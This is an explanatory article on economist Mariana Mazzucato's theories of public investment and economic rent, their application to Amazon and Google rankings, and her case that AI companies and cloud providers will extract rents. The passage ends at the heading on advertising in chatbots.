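# Mariana Mazzucato on AI rents, market power and public-purpose governance

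## Mazzucato's career and her theory of public investment, value and rent

Mariana Mazzucato (born 1968) is an economist at University College London who studies where innovation comes from and who profits from it. She argues that governments paid for much of the technology that today's largest digital companies rely on, and that these companies now collect income they did not create. She expects artificial intelligence to follow the same course unless governments shape its market early. She developed her arguments about public investment and unearned income in two books, published in 2013 and 2018, before AI became one of her main subjects.

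Mazzucato wrote her doctorate, completed at the New School in New York in 1999, on how firms' market shares evolve, and in her early research she studied why some firms in an industry stay ahead of others for so long. This work draws on Joseph Schumpeter, who held that capitalism advances through innovators who win a temporary monopoly and then lose it to the next innovator. Whether high profits are temporary or lasting has remained a question in everything she has written since. She held a chair at the University of Sussex from 2011 and moved in 2017 to UCL, where she founded the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. She has advised the European Commission on its research programme, chaired a World Health Organization council on the economics of health, and now sits on UNESCO's expert group on AI governance. Dugmore (2026), in *Mariana Mazzucato, rockstar economist*, describes a working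 day that included meetings with the British energy department and the WHO's chief economist.

### Who paid for the iPhone

*The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) began as a pamphlet that Mazzucato wrote for the think tank Demos, partly to persuade the British government not to cut spending. Its best-known chapter traces technologies in the iPhone to public funding. The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. The US military built GPS, and Siri came out of a DARPA-funded research project. The touchscreen came partly from the work of Wayne Westerman, a doctoral student at the publicly funded University of Delaware with a National Science Foundation scholarship, who later co-founded the company FingerWorks. In her account, Apple's skill was in spotting such technologies early, combining them and designing the product around the user.

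From this history she draws a conclusion about money. The inference runs roughly as follows:

1. The early stages of these technologies were so uncertain that private investors mostly stayed away, and the state paid.
2. Companies came in later, when much of the risk had passed, and turned the technologies into products.
3. Taxpayers absorbed the losses on projects that failed, while shareholders kept the gains on those that succeeded.
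4. Whoever carries the risk of an investment has a claim on its return.
5. The public therefore has a claim to a share of the gains.

The first three steps are historical claims, and the fourth is a principle. Any venture capitalist would insist on the same principle for a private fund, which covers its many failures with its stake in the few successes. The state has only taxes for that purpose, and Mazzucato complains that companies such as Apple arrange their affairs to pay little tax.

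Critics have first challenged Mazzucato's account of the history. In *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015), Alberto Mingardi, who directs the Istituto Bruno Leoni, a free-market think tank in Milan, accepts that public money was present but denies that anyone intended the results. He points out that the National Science Foundation awards some 2,000 doctoral scholarships like Westerman's every year, and that nobody there was aiming to create a phone. He treats the commercial internet as a spillover from defence spending, and cites the historian Price Fishback, who judged military money sufficient for the early technologies but arguably not necessary. The economist Arthur Diamond adds that officials lack the immersion in a problem that lets entrepreneurs follow hunches.

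In the IMF's *Taking on the critics* (2020), Mazzucato answered that the United States spent billions of dollars on GPS long before a company like Uber could depend on it, and that the government set up DARPA precisely to take risks. This shows that public investment came first, but it does not rebut Mingardi's point that the Pentagon did not plan for such uses. His objection counts against the idea that governments can steer innovation towards a chosen result, and so against the "missions" she later recommended. But the public's claim to a share of the returns holds up fairly well, since investors keep their stake even when they succeed by luck.

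Other critics argue that paying for a component is not the same as creating the product. Wennberg and Sandström's *Questioning the Entrepreneurial State* (2022) brought together 30 scholars who oppose her thesis, including Sinclair Davidson and Jason Potts of RMIT University. Davidson and Potts argue that no innovation had occurred until somebody saw that people could use a military network to trade or share pictures of cats. They also ask why rivals with every reason to copy Apple's skill at integration failed to do so for decades if that skill was a small thing. Christian Sandström has also objected to the list of parts because it omits the transistor, the integrated circuit and the digital image sensor, which he credits to commercial developers.

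The critics seem right that funding a part is not making the whole, but Mazzucato's argument doesn't require it to be. Someone who pays for part of a product can claim part of the return, and even Wennberg and Sandström grant that successful products often follow military projects and subsidised research. The difficulty is working out how large the public's share should be, such as what fraction of the profit on a phone is attributable to a scholarship in Delaware. Stian Westlake, then at the British innovation foundation Nesta, raised this problem in 2014. He noted that the public already collects a return, because consumers get products worth more to them than the price and governments tax the profits. He also cited work by the economist Jonathan Haskel suggesting that firms spend about eight times as much on design, business models and supply chains as on research and development. Westlake's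 objection weakens step 3 more than objections about intentions do, because it shifts the dispute from principle to whether taxes and the benefit to consumers already add up to a fair return.

McCloskey and Mingardi (2020), in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State*, object mainly that Mazzucato picks out individual successes, according to the Washington Examiner's *In defense of the entrepreneur*. Mingardi had earlier argued that successes would be easy to find because government spending in Western democracies grew from about 10 percent of GDP to more than 40 percent over the twentieth century, and some of it was bound to be spent near an important invention. Britain, by contrast, industrialised while its government spent mainly on defence and war debt. McCloskey and Mingardi trace modern wealth to a change in political and social rhetoric in north-western Europe between 1517 and 1789,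 and give the state's guidance no credit for it.

Mazzucato also discusses failures, including Concorde and Solyndra, an American solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 despite government support. She argues that the state was attempting something harder than most businesses attempt, which is a fair reply to anyone who treats one bankruptcy as proof of incompetence. But neither this reply nor a set of famous cases can show how often state investments succeed. The cases do show that states can fund radical technologies when the payoff is remote, which is enough to support the state's claim to a share of the gains.

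### Rent, and why a price proves little

The second half of her theory concerns economic rent, which is income that doesn't come from contributing to production. Suppose that handling a card payment costs a firm 30 cents, including wages, machines and an ordinary return for its investors. Competition among many firms would keep the fee near 30 cents. But a firm that controls the only terminal shops can use might charge a dollar for the same service. The extra 70 cents is rent because it exceeds what a competitive market would pay, and the firm earns it by controlling something scarce rather than by producing more.

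A firm in the competitive market that invents a way to handle the payment for 20 cents and still charges 30 also earns more than the ordinary return. But the saving is real, and the extra 10 cents lasts only until rivals copy the method. Schumpeter saw this temporary profit as the reward for innovation, and without some such reward fewer people would try to innovate. In *Mapping modern economic rents*, Mazzucato, Ryan-Collins and Gouzoulis (2023) therefore separate "good" rents, which drive innovation and growth, from "bad" ones, which feed stagnation and inequality. They call their framework a first step and acknowledge "grey areas" in the subtitle.

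Many cases are hard to classify. If the inventor buys up every rival that might copy the method, the 10 cents changes from a temporary reward into a rent of control, even though that year's accounts stay the same. Apple's long run of high profits fits either description. Davidson and Potts read it as proof of rare ability, but someone who looked at Apple's control over its devices could read the same profits as a rent of control.

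In *The Value of Everything* (2018), Mazzucato explains why, in her view, economists stopped asking whether income was earned or unearned. Earlier economists began with a theory of value and judged prices by it. Modern economics reversed the order, so whatever fetches a price counts as valuable. In *Takers and Makers*, adapted from the book, she calls the resulting defence of high incomes circular: people earn income because they are productive, and they are judged productive because they earn income, so no income can be unearned. One of her examples is a leukaemia treatment priced at half a million dollars. Its maker justified the price by the treatment's value to patients, although taxpayers had put 200 million dollars towards its discovery. Another is a bank's profit from a currency crisis, which she calls rent.

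Mazzucato does not accept price as proof of value, but her alternative is less definite than the book's reputation suggests. She says that the line between productive and unproductive work has rarely come from scientific measurement and has always involved politics, and that she does not want to sort activities into two categories. She wants people to argue about value openly and to consider the whole chain of contributors. This position is consistent, but it means her theory can be used to question a claim to have created wealth, not to settle it.

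Davidson and Potts consider the concept of rent a relic. They argue that Adam Smith and David Ricardo needed it because they tied value to labour or cost and so could not explain why untouched land fetched a price. In their view, the puzzle disappeared once economists in the 1870s located value in what buyers want, and what classical economists called rent was really a return on somebody's insight. Their example, taken from Smith, is kelp, a seaweed that earned nothing until people learned to extract from it the salts used in making soap.

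This may well be right about Smith, but it does not affect the payment terminal example. The extra 70 cents is measured against a competitive price and does not depend on a labour theory of value. Davidson and Potts themselves accept that modern economics keeps a version of rent for cases where supply cannot expand. Their stronger criticism is that Mazzucato and her co-authors never showed, in a 2021 essay on platforms, that platforms are such a case.

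Some scholars who share Mazzucato's dislike of rentiers object to contrasting them with entrepreneurs. *Critical approaches to rentiership* (Birch and Ward, 2023) describes their argument that this contrast echoes a moral one between "makers" and "takers" and implies that there is a good, productive capitalism to return to. Mazzucato's refusal to draw a stark divide partly answers this objection, although the phrase "makers and takers" comes from her own subtitle.

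### Digital feudalism

Mazzucato combined her arguments about public investment and rent in *Preventing Digital Feudalism*, a 2019 essay for Project Syndicate. She writes that taxpayers funded the key technologies behind the platforms, such as the internet and GPS, so even the phrase "tech giants" gives the companies too much credit. The platforms then took rents from consumers and workers by controlling access to buyers, much as landowners profited from rising land prices in the seventeenth century and the robber barons from scarce oil. Amazon and Google began by bringing in a wide range of suppliers (Amazon sold her own first book, which few shops would have stocked). Later, she says, they favoured their own brands and put businesses that did not advertise at a severe disadvantage. Workers lose out because their contracts let the companies avoid paying for health insurance and other benefits.

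She wants policymakers to look at how a platform's algorithms divide value between consumers, suppliers and the platform itself, rather than at its size, which she does not object to in itself. Services that become more useful as more people join tend to produce large companies, as telephones did, and she sees no reason why many smaller Googles would behave better than one.

The essay borrows the term "surveillance capitalism" from Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School. Zuboff uses it for a business model in which companies record what people do, keep more data than the service requires, and sell predictions of what those people will do next. She calls the excess data "behavioral surplus". Mazzucato shares Zuboff's alarm but puts more emphasis on market position and on who paid for the technology. A search engine that kept no personal data could still charge a rent for the top of the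 page. Her remedy therefore differs from Zuboff's. She would use journey data from Google Maps to improve public transport, a proposal that accepts data collection but disputes who gets to use the data.

Davidson and Potts find a contradiction in the later 2021 essay, which concedes that one person's data is worth perhaps a few dollars a year. They argue that if the data is worth so little, the platform's owners must have created the rest of the value. But a few dollars from each of a billion people is still several billion dollars, and the rent on access to buyers does not depend on the price of data. They also argue, more convincingly, that Facebook is not a secure landlord, because it displaced MySpace and newer platforms threaten it in turn.

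Critics, mostly on the left, have also objected to the word "feudalism". Evgeny Morozov's 2022 essay *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* put Mazzucato on a long list of thinkers who had flirted with the idea. He wrote that she used it to mean the unearned income of tech platforms, and that it gave her a media-friendly way to repeat her earlier arguments. He saw the popularity of "feudal-speak" as a sign of intellectual weakness. For Marxists, feudalism is a system in which lords take the surplus from peasants openly, by law or custom backed by violence, and have little reason to make production more efficient. Under capitalism, by contrast, economic need compels people to sell their labour.

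The feudal label fails that test, because merchants pay Amazon to reach its buyers and are not compelled by force. It does better on the other definition Morozov reviews, common among non-Marxist historians, in which feudalism means living under private powers whose rules people had no part in making and whose decisions they cannot appeal. That might describe a seller whose listing has dropped out of sight. Durand called Morozov's critique salutary in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers*. *Same as it ever was*, a reply in New Left Review by another of Morozov's targets, argues that the analogy points to a real possibility that digital capitalism is turning into something else.

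Mazzucato still uses the phrase "digital feudalism", though she has never claimed that capitalism is over. Her Project Syndicate author page lists a February 2025 piece, *Resisting Digital Feudalism*, which calls for shaping AI before it becomes another means of extracting rent. Her argument depends on whether platforms extract rent, whatever the system is called, but the 2019 essay did not estimate that rent. Her later work on "algorithmic attention rents", with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss, looks for evidence in the platforms' own rankings.

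## Algorithmic attention rents: how platforms can profit from worse rankings

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato set out their theory in a 2023 working paper, which the journal *Data & Policy* published in 2024. They begin with the economist Herbert Simon, who observed around 1970 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A shopper looking for baby wipes on Amazon could compare hundreds of listings, but most people take one of the first results that seems good enough, a habit Simon called satisficing.

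Relying on the top results makes sense as long as the ranking is good. Strauss (2024), in *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, describes the order of results as a shortcut that saves time and thought, and notes that content visible without scrolling gets 57 percent of viewing time. But people keep using the shortcut after the ranking gets worse, because they don't look further down, where the better results are. A platform can therefore give the top position to something worse than the best result its algorithm could show and still get the clicks. The gain from doing so is an algorithmic attention rent. On a shopping site, the inferior item is usually a sponsored result, whose seller has paid for its position. On a social network, it may be an addictive video that keeps people scrolling past more advertisements.

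Sellers used to reach the top through organic results, which the platform ranks by relevance and without payment. Now they have to pay the platform for that visibility, and these payments are a pecuniary rent.

The theory also explains why this happens late in a platform's life. A young platform has to win users from rivals and persuade sellers to join, so it shows the best results it can. Once it has enough buyers and sellers, each group stays because the other is there. Growth slows, but shareholders still expect higher profits, and selling positions at the top of the page is an easy way to produce them. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024), in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, describe how Amazon moved from pursuing growth above all else to a "quest for profit" built on an advertising business then worth $37.7 billion a year. By 2025 advertising brought in $68.6 billion, according to Insurance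 Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026).

The account of algorithmic attention rents starts from how platforms manage attention and turn it into revenue, whereas Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism starts from data. Chernovol also stresses this difference in *Kirill Chernovol on M. Mazzucato's book "Rent in the Digital Age"*. A platform can use the same purchase history to find the right product for a shopper or to work out which wrong one she will accept, so knowing that it has the data isn't enough to tell whether it is extracting a rent. Rankings are more practical to examine because outsiders can see them.

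Many antitrust scholars doubt that such a rent could last. Herbert Hovenkamp, whom Strauss quotes, argues that monopoly is unrealistic where buyers can switch quickly and at little cost. Strauss and colleagues reply that this assumes shoppers know what they are missing. They define dominance as a platform's ability to profit while disregarding much of the information it holds about products and users. Their reply is more convincing for small losses of quality than for large ones, which shoppers would eventually notice, so competition probably still limits the size of the rent.

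### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people search a shopping site for the same thing. The top position gets 300 clicks and the second gets 150. The best match costs $20 and used to hold the top position. The seller of a worse match, priced at $23.40, now buys that position for $1.20 a click, which moves the best match to second.

- The platform collects 300 × $1.20 = $360.
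- The displaced seller gets 150 clicks instead of 300, and has to pay to get its old place back.
- Anyone who buys the top product pays $3.40 more, or 17 percent, for something that suits them less.

If one click in five leads to a sale, 60 buyers together pay $204 extra. The advertiser has spent $6 on ads for each sale, so the higher price covers only part of that spending and the rest comes out of its margin.

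Only part of the $360 is rent. If running the search engine and the advertising system for these searches cost $100, including an ordinary return for investors, the rent would be $260. For a real platform, outsiders can estimate the price difference and the lost clicks fairly well, but they have no good figure for the running costs and ordinary return.

### Prices and clicks on Amazon

O'Reilly, Strauss, Mazzucato and a fourth author tested the theory in 2024 on more than 2,000 Amazon searches. For the three most-clicked products in each search, they related clicks to price, relevance and prominence on the screen. On average, products in the top ads cost 17 percent more than their organic counterparts and were one-third less relevant. Prominence strongly predicted clicks. Shoppers responded less to price and relevance within the first five results, four of which were typically ads, than elsewhere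 on the page.

Independent researchers found a similar price gap. Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, ran 3,237 popular search terms through Amazon six times a day for two months in 2022. Products in the top ads cost about 16 percent more than those in similarly placed organic results.

*Sponsored is the New Organic* (Dash, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) audited 4,800 Amazon searches in the United States, India, Germany and France. Ads made up nearly 30 percent of the results, and in about 85 percent of searches at least one ad appeared above the first organic result. The researchers used Amazon's own organic results to judge relevance, and about half of the top ads did not appear in the first three pages of them. The top ads cost more than the top organic results in 71 percent of cases in the United States and 81 percent in Germany. Customer ratings differed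 less consistently, with the ads having the lower average rating in 44 percent of cases in the United States and 60 percent in France.

The price gap is therefore well established, but it is less clear whether the gap measures a rent, or even whether the ads leave shoppers worse off.

### Do the ads harm buyers and sellers?

Comparisons like these use Amazon's organic order as a guide to what shoppers want. But Amazon builds that order partly from earlier clicks and purchases, so a good new product starts low and an ad for it looks irrelevant. The order may also favour Amazon itself. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, found that Amazon's own brands ranked above observably similar products, with a boost 30 to 60 percent as large as the boost ads receive. Waldfogel (2024) found that the treatment of Amazon's brands later changed in both Europe and the United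 States, while the treatment of other common brands did not. If the organic list already favours the platform, comparing ads with that list understates the harm.

Yu instead estimated from purchases how much buyers value each product. Organic rank was only a moderate guide to that value, but advertised products were still worth less to buyers on average than organic products in similar positions. The finding that ads are worse therefore doesn't depend on trusting Amazon's ranking.

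Another weakness of the click results is that a product may rank high because people already like it. In Yu's data, moving up one place was associated with 1.25 percent more sales, but only 0.36 percent more once he controlled for recent changes in demand. The effect was several times larger near the top of the page, but the simple correlation exaggerated it about threefold there too. The 2024 Amazon study may overstate the effect of position in the same way, although it accounted for relevance and price. Separate evidence that people trust the ranking comes from *How Does Ranking Affect User Choice in Online Search?* by Glick, Richards and colleagues, which found that a high rank attracts clicks mainly because the search engine's reputation leads users to trust the link.

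Amazon presents advertising as a way for new sellers to get noticed. Yu's evidence partly supports this, because the top ads had far fewer reviews than nearby organic products and had been on sale for about a year less. But Dash and colleagues found that about half of the top advertised products had more than 1,000 ratings, while the median product in their data had between 8 and 57, depending on the country. The two findings are compatible because ads help products that are newer than the bestsellers but already much better known than most products on Amazon. A seller starting from nothing seems to benefit less often.

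Advertising income may also pay for something users would otherwise have to fund. On Google it supports a free search engine. On Amazon it may hold down the commission, which for most products in Yu's data was 15 or 17 percent of the price. Yu built a model of buyers, sellers and Amazon to see what would happen if organic results replaced every ad:

| | Commission stays the same | Amazon resets its commission |
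|---|---|---|
| Commission rate | no change | up 4.7 percentage points |
| Benefit to consumers | up 12.6% | down 4.3% |
| Sellers' profits | up 14.1% | down 8.4% |

Advertising restrains the commission because sellers with thin margins bid less for ads, so without ads Amazon would lose this reason to keep its commission down. This counts against a simple reading of the theory, in which removing ads would return the rent to buyers and sellers. It fits better with Mazzucato's broader claim, because only a company with considerable power over its sellers could raise its commission that far. Yu also found that showing fewer ads than Amazon did in 2022 would be better for both buyers and sellers, and suggests capping ads rather than banning them.

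The model assumes that purchases reveal what people value, an assumption O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato would reject. If shoppers buy the top result because they trust its position, the model may overestimate the ads' value. Yu partly relaxed the assumption and reported similar results, but the model covers only short-term effects.

### Earnings on Patreon

The theory also covers social networks, where algorithms determine whose posts people see. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato 2026, first issued in 2025) studies these networks through Patreon, a site where fans pay creators such as musicians and podcasters for extra material. Patreon does little to find audiences for its creators, so the authors use income there as a rough measure of the attention a creator gets on YouTube, Instagram or another outside platform. They bought earnings data for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024,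 and kept only creators who used one outside platform or none.

They measured inequality with an exponent, α, which describes how quickly the number of creators falls as earnings rise. If α is 2, half as many creators earn above $2,000 as above $1,000. A lower α means top earners get a larger share of the money. YouTube's α was 1.8 in 2024, and Instagram's fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. Earnings were less concentrated on Twitter/X, where α was 2.35.

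The authors connect α to algorithms with a simple model. A share γ of clicks goes to creators at random, and the rest goes to creators in proportion to the attention they already have. This gives:

α = 1 + 1/(1 − γ)

With no random clicks, α would be 2, and if half of all clicks were random, it would be 3. The formula cannot produce a value below 2, but the 2024 estimates for YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook are all lower than that, so something besides this process must be concentrating earnings. One possibility the authors mention is that bigger creators turn viewers into paying fans at a higher rate. If income per viewer rose with the fourth root of audience size, an exponent of 2 for attention would become 1.8 for earnings.

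Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato acknowledge that they cannot isolate the algorithm's effect from differences in who joins each platform and how willing their audiences are to pay. On Twitter/X, for example, 58 percent of the creators in 2024 made adult content. Even better data on earnings would not show whether inequality reflects an attention rent. Users may want to watch the same few stars, and an attention rent exists only if the platform could have shown them something better.

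### The cases against Google and Amazon

US courts have found that Google broke the law, though mostly on other grounds. Two federal judges ruled that it had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in advertising tools. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) regrets that both declined to break it up. (Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.) The search case was largely about how Google kept its users, by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine, rather than how it ranked results. But in his 2024 ruling Judge Amit Mehta also cited an internal Google study, which indicated that the company would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. That comes close to dominance as Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato define it, although it doesn't show that Google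 acted on the finding.

Google and the government have both appealed in the search case. Google argues that "competition on the merits" never violates antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), which covers its brief. The government wants to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, which Mehta allowed to continue. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In the advertising case, Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the judge ordered Google to open up its technology but refused to order a breakup, and that the Justice Department may still appeal that refusal.

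The Amazon cases bear more directly on rankings. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of replacing relevant organic results with ads and deliberately adding "junk ads". Dash and colleagues cite a further allegation that Amazon's own studies found that the extra advertising revenue outweighed the sales lost through worse results. If proven at trial, this would be better evidence for the theory than any outside audit, because Amazon can vary the number of ads and watch what shoppers do. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* described a dispute in October over whether the trial could start in late March. At the end of November, Rhodes (2026) gave the date as 29 March 2027 in *Price Fixing*.

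The FTC (2026) and 22 states filed a new suit on 31 August over the price of the ads. In a standard auction of this kind, a seller who bids $15 against a rival's $12 wins and pays $12.01. According to TechSpot, the FTC alleges that from 2018 Amazon stopped relying solely on the rival's bid and used an internal pricing tool, which cost 1.2 million advertisers more than $20 billion. If the allegation is true, the extra revenue would be a pecuniary rent that Amazon could collect without making any ranking worse.

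Amazon replies that average winning bids for search ads fell by 50 percent between 2019 and 2025, and that about 92 percent of ads do not go to the highest bidder because Amazon also weighs relevance. The second point is evidence that the top slot does not simply go to whoever pays most. But the most relevant ad can still be worse than the organic result it displaces, and total ad spending can rise even as bids per click fall if Amazon shows more ads.

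Strauss is unsure whether antitrust law fits the problem and leans towards consumer protection. In his 2024 slides he asks whether poor information on Amazon is related to market power at all, and he thinks more competition is unlikely to fix many of the harms.

### What company reports leave out

In papers published between 2021 and 2023, Mazzucato, Strauss, O'Reilly and the economist Josh Ryan-Collins proposed a remedy that would not require anyone to prove a violation first. Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The report divides a company into the segments its senior managers use to run it, and a segment generally needs its own accounts only when it reaches 10 percent of the company's revenue, profit or assets. The largest companies can therefore have very big businesses that they don't report separately. Amazon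 publishes its advertising revenue but not the profit on it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports a single profit figure for a segment that includes Search, YouTube, Maps and Android. Free products are even harder to track, because the rules cover money and users of these products provide attention instead.

The authors want large platforms to publish, for each major product, the non-financial operating metrics they use to run themselves. These include the number of users, the time they spend, the share of the screen given to ads, and details of how the platform turns attention into revenue. The companies already collect such figures, so publishing them should cost little.

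An investigator could then follow a single product over several years. If ads took up more of the screen and sellers paid more per sale, while shoppers took longer to find what they bought, extraction would be a likely explanation. If shoppers found things faster as ads increased, the ads would probably be informing them. Identifying the best ranking the platform could have shown would still require experiments or access to the algorithm. Separate profit figures for advertising would help outsiders estimate the amount that the invented example put at $100.

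Regulators have adopted only parts of this. In November 2023 the US accounting standards body required companies to report the main expenses of each segment, but not user numbers or advertising shares. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online platforms to publish their average monthly EU users every six months and explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also keep a public archive of the ads they show. The Act does not require platforms to publish time spent or the share of the screen given to ads. Voluntary reporting has sometimes become less detailed. In 2024 Meta stopped publishing separate user numbers for Facebook and kept only a combined count for all its apps.

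## Why she expects AI companies to extract rents

Mazzucato expects AI companies to change as Amazon and Google did, serving users well at first and charging for access once people depend on them. In an April 2024 column for Project Syndicate, she and the economist Fausto Gernone warned that AI could follow the platforms into "value extraction, insidious monetization, and deteriorating information quality". She returned to the subject in two more columns in February 2025. She wrote *Resisting digital feudalism* alone and *Governing AI for the public interest* with Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission. PubAffairs Bruxelles republished the first, and Arab News republished the second.

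The columns make four main charges: AI companies use creators' work without paying for it, a few cloud companies control the computing power, private firms hire away the experts governments need, and advertisers may come to shape the answers people get. Mazzucato and Valletti accept that economists' estimates of how much AI will add to productivity range from 0.07 to 1.3 percent a year, but their concern is who will collect the gains.

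Mazzucato wants governments to act early because a technology's design affects who can profit from it. The internet's designers kept the network neutral about what it carried, so anyone online could build on it. By contrast, a private monopoly, AT&T, controlled most of the telephone system. In 1955 it persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to ban a noise-reducing attachment. An appeals court overturned the ban a year later, which complicates her example, but the case still shows why a network's owner might stop others from improving it.

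### Creators and the digital commons

AI models learn from text, images and recordings that other people made. Mazzucato and Gernone object to AI companies copying this work without paying for it, and expect the companies to keep users inside their own services, which would leave less value for the artists. Mazzucato and Valletti extend the argument to the whole public internet, which they call a digital commons, and treat free use of it as a windfall. The Tablet's review of her 2026 book describes a similar complaint on behalf of billions of users whose data and content feed AI.

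The first US rulings gave creators a mixed result. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books without permission under "fair use", an exception to copyright, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, largely because the authors offered too little evidence that AI output would hurt their sales. Some publishers have negotiated payment instead. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

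These payments may not reach the people Mazzucato has in mind. Cory Doctorow, the writer who coined "enshittification" for the decline of platforms, warns artists not to let their bosses make the fight over AI about intellectual property. In *Inefficiency is bad, actually* (2026), he argues that winning on those terms would make bosses richer and artists poorer.

It's also hard to say how much of an AI company's income is a rent on other people's work. Training on a web page does not use the page up, and one page contributes very little to a model, so working out a fair share is even harder than it was for the iPhone. The loss is easier to see when an AI answer replaces a visit to the source. The Pew Research Center found that Americans clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of searches without one. Some of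 that gap may exist because certain kinds of questions are more likely to trigger a summary. Still, the finding is better evidence for the worry that value stays inside AI services than the court rulings are for the complaint about copying.

### Cloud computing and chips

Mazzucato argues that even if AI cost nothing to build, people would still need Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's computers to run it. In their column, she and Valletti put the three companies' combined share of the cloud market at 67 percent. That matches the early 2024 shares of 31, 25 and 11 percent in Synergy Research Group's *Huge Cloud Market Sees a Strong Bounce in Growth Rate*. The figure was out of date when the column appeared, because Synergy had reclassified some of Microsoft's revenue as software later in 2024, and *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024) put the total at 64 percent.

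Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Amazon had 26 percent of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Their combined 61 percent matches Synergy's figure for 2023 in *Cloud Market Share Trends*, although the market more than doubled in between. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, gave 67 percent for the previous quarter, possibly using a narrower definition of the market. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time in the third quarter, with 2 and 3 percent.

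These shares cover all kinds of cloud services, so they are only a rough guide to who controls AI. The research group Epoch AI counts specialised AI chips instead, and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic got almost all of their computing power from cloud companies. Mazzucato's concern about concentration therefore applies more strongly to AI chips than to the cloud market she cited, though the group of owners is somewhat larger.

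A company can gain a high market share by being cheaper or better, so a high share doesn't prove that it earns a rent. Britain's competition regulator found more direct evidence in July 2025, when it concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns above their cost of capital in their cloud businesses, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year.

Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs in its 2025 financial year. Some of that paid for research, and some was probably the temporary reward that Schumpeter expected innovators to earn. Its largest customers have since become rivals. Google now holds more AI computing power than any other company, mostly on chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI. Amazon invested in Anthropic in 2023, and according to Oman Observer's *Amazon and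 Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy*, an Amazon executive said in a private message that Anthropic had won the deal by agreeing to use Amazon's chips. But if the cloud companies end Nvidia's dominance, they may keep much of the rent.

### Competing models and loss-making labs

Competition among AI models looks much stronger. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly taken the lead from one another, and Chinese companies offer strong "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Prices have also fallen quickly. Stanford University's AI Index found that the cost of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Computing power isn't concentrated in one lab either. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025.

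This competition can coexist with rents in cloud and chips, and may even increase them. AI labs bid against each other for chips and data centres, which raises suppliers' income much as farmers bidding for scarce fertile land raise the landlord's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab earns $10 billion and spends $9 billion on computing and $4 billion on everything else. It loses $3 billion. If the computing would cost $5 billion in a competitive market, the lab is paying its suppliers a rent of $4 billion while making no profit.

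Kayser-Bril's *Maybe there is no AI bubble* (2026) describes AI companies as utterly unable to generate profits. A lab isn't extracting a rent from users while it charges them less than its costs. Its investors may hope for one later, as Amazon's did while the company put growth first, but they may be wrong. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy, expects many of the new cloud companies to struggle for profits and some to merge or be bought. Mazzucato's forecast would become more plausible if only a few labs survived and then raised their prices.

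In January 2025, the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to leading American models with much less computing power. Mazzucato asked whether such efficiency could break the cloud companies' "stranglehold" but thought it was too early to tell. It had not broken their hold by late 2026, when cloud spending was 55 percent higher than a year earlier. Cheaper models attract more use, and most of that use still runs in data centres. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, also concludes that concentration had deepened in the three years since Mazzucato first warned about it with Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO.

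DeepSeek shows that a company can build a strong model without owning a large share of the world's chips, since all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* also raises the possibility that demand for centralised computing will decline over time. That could happen if people ran more models on their own phones and laptops, which would weaken the cloud companies, whereas cheaper training has not.

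### Loss of public expertise

Mazzucato accuses technology companies of using their rents to hire talent away from public institutions, and asks what happens when five companies hold most of the technical knowledge. This concentration of expertise might do more to preserve rents than to create them, because a government without experts would struggle to detect them.

Hiring has moved in the direction she describes. Stanford's AI Index found that 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada joined industry in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011. Most of that loss was to universities, because few graduates had gone into government before. Mazzucato also blames decades of outsourcing to consultants, which governments chose themselves. The loss is partly reversible, as Britain has since recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to its AI Security Institute, but the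 institute still relies on companies for early access to their models.

### Advertising in chatbots

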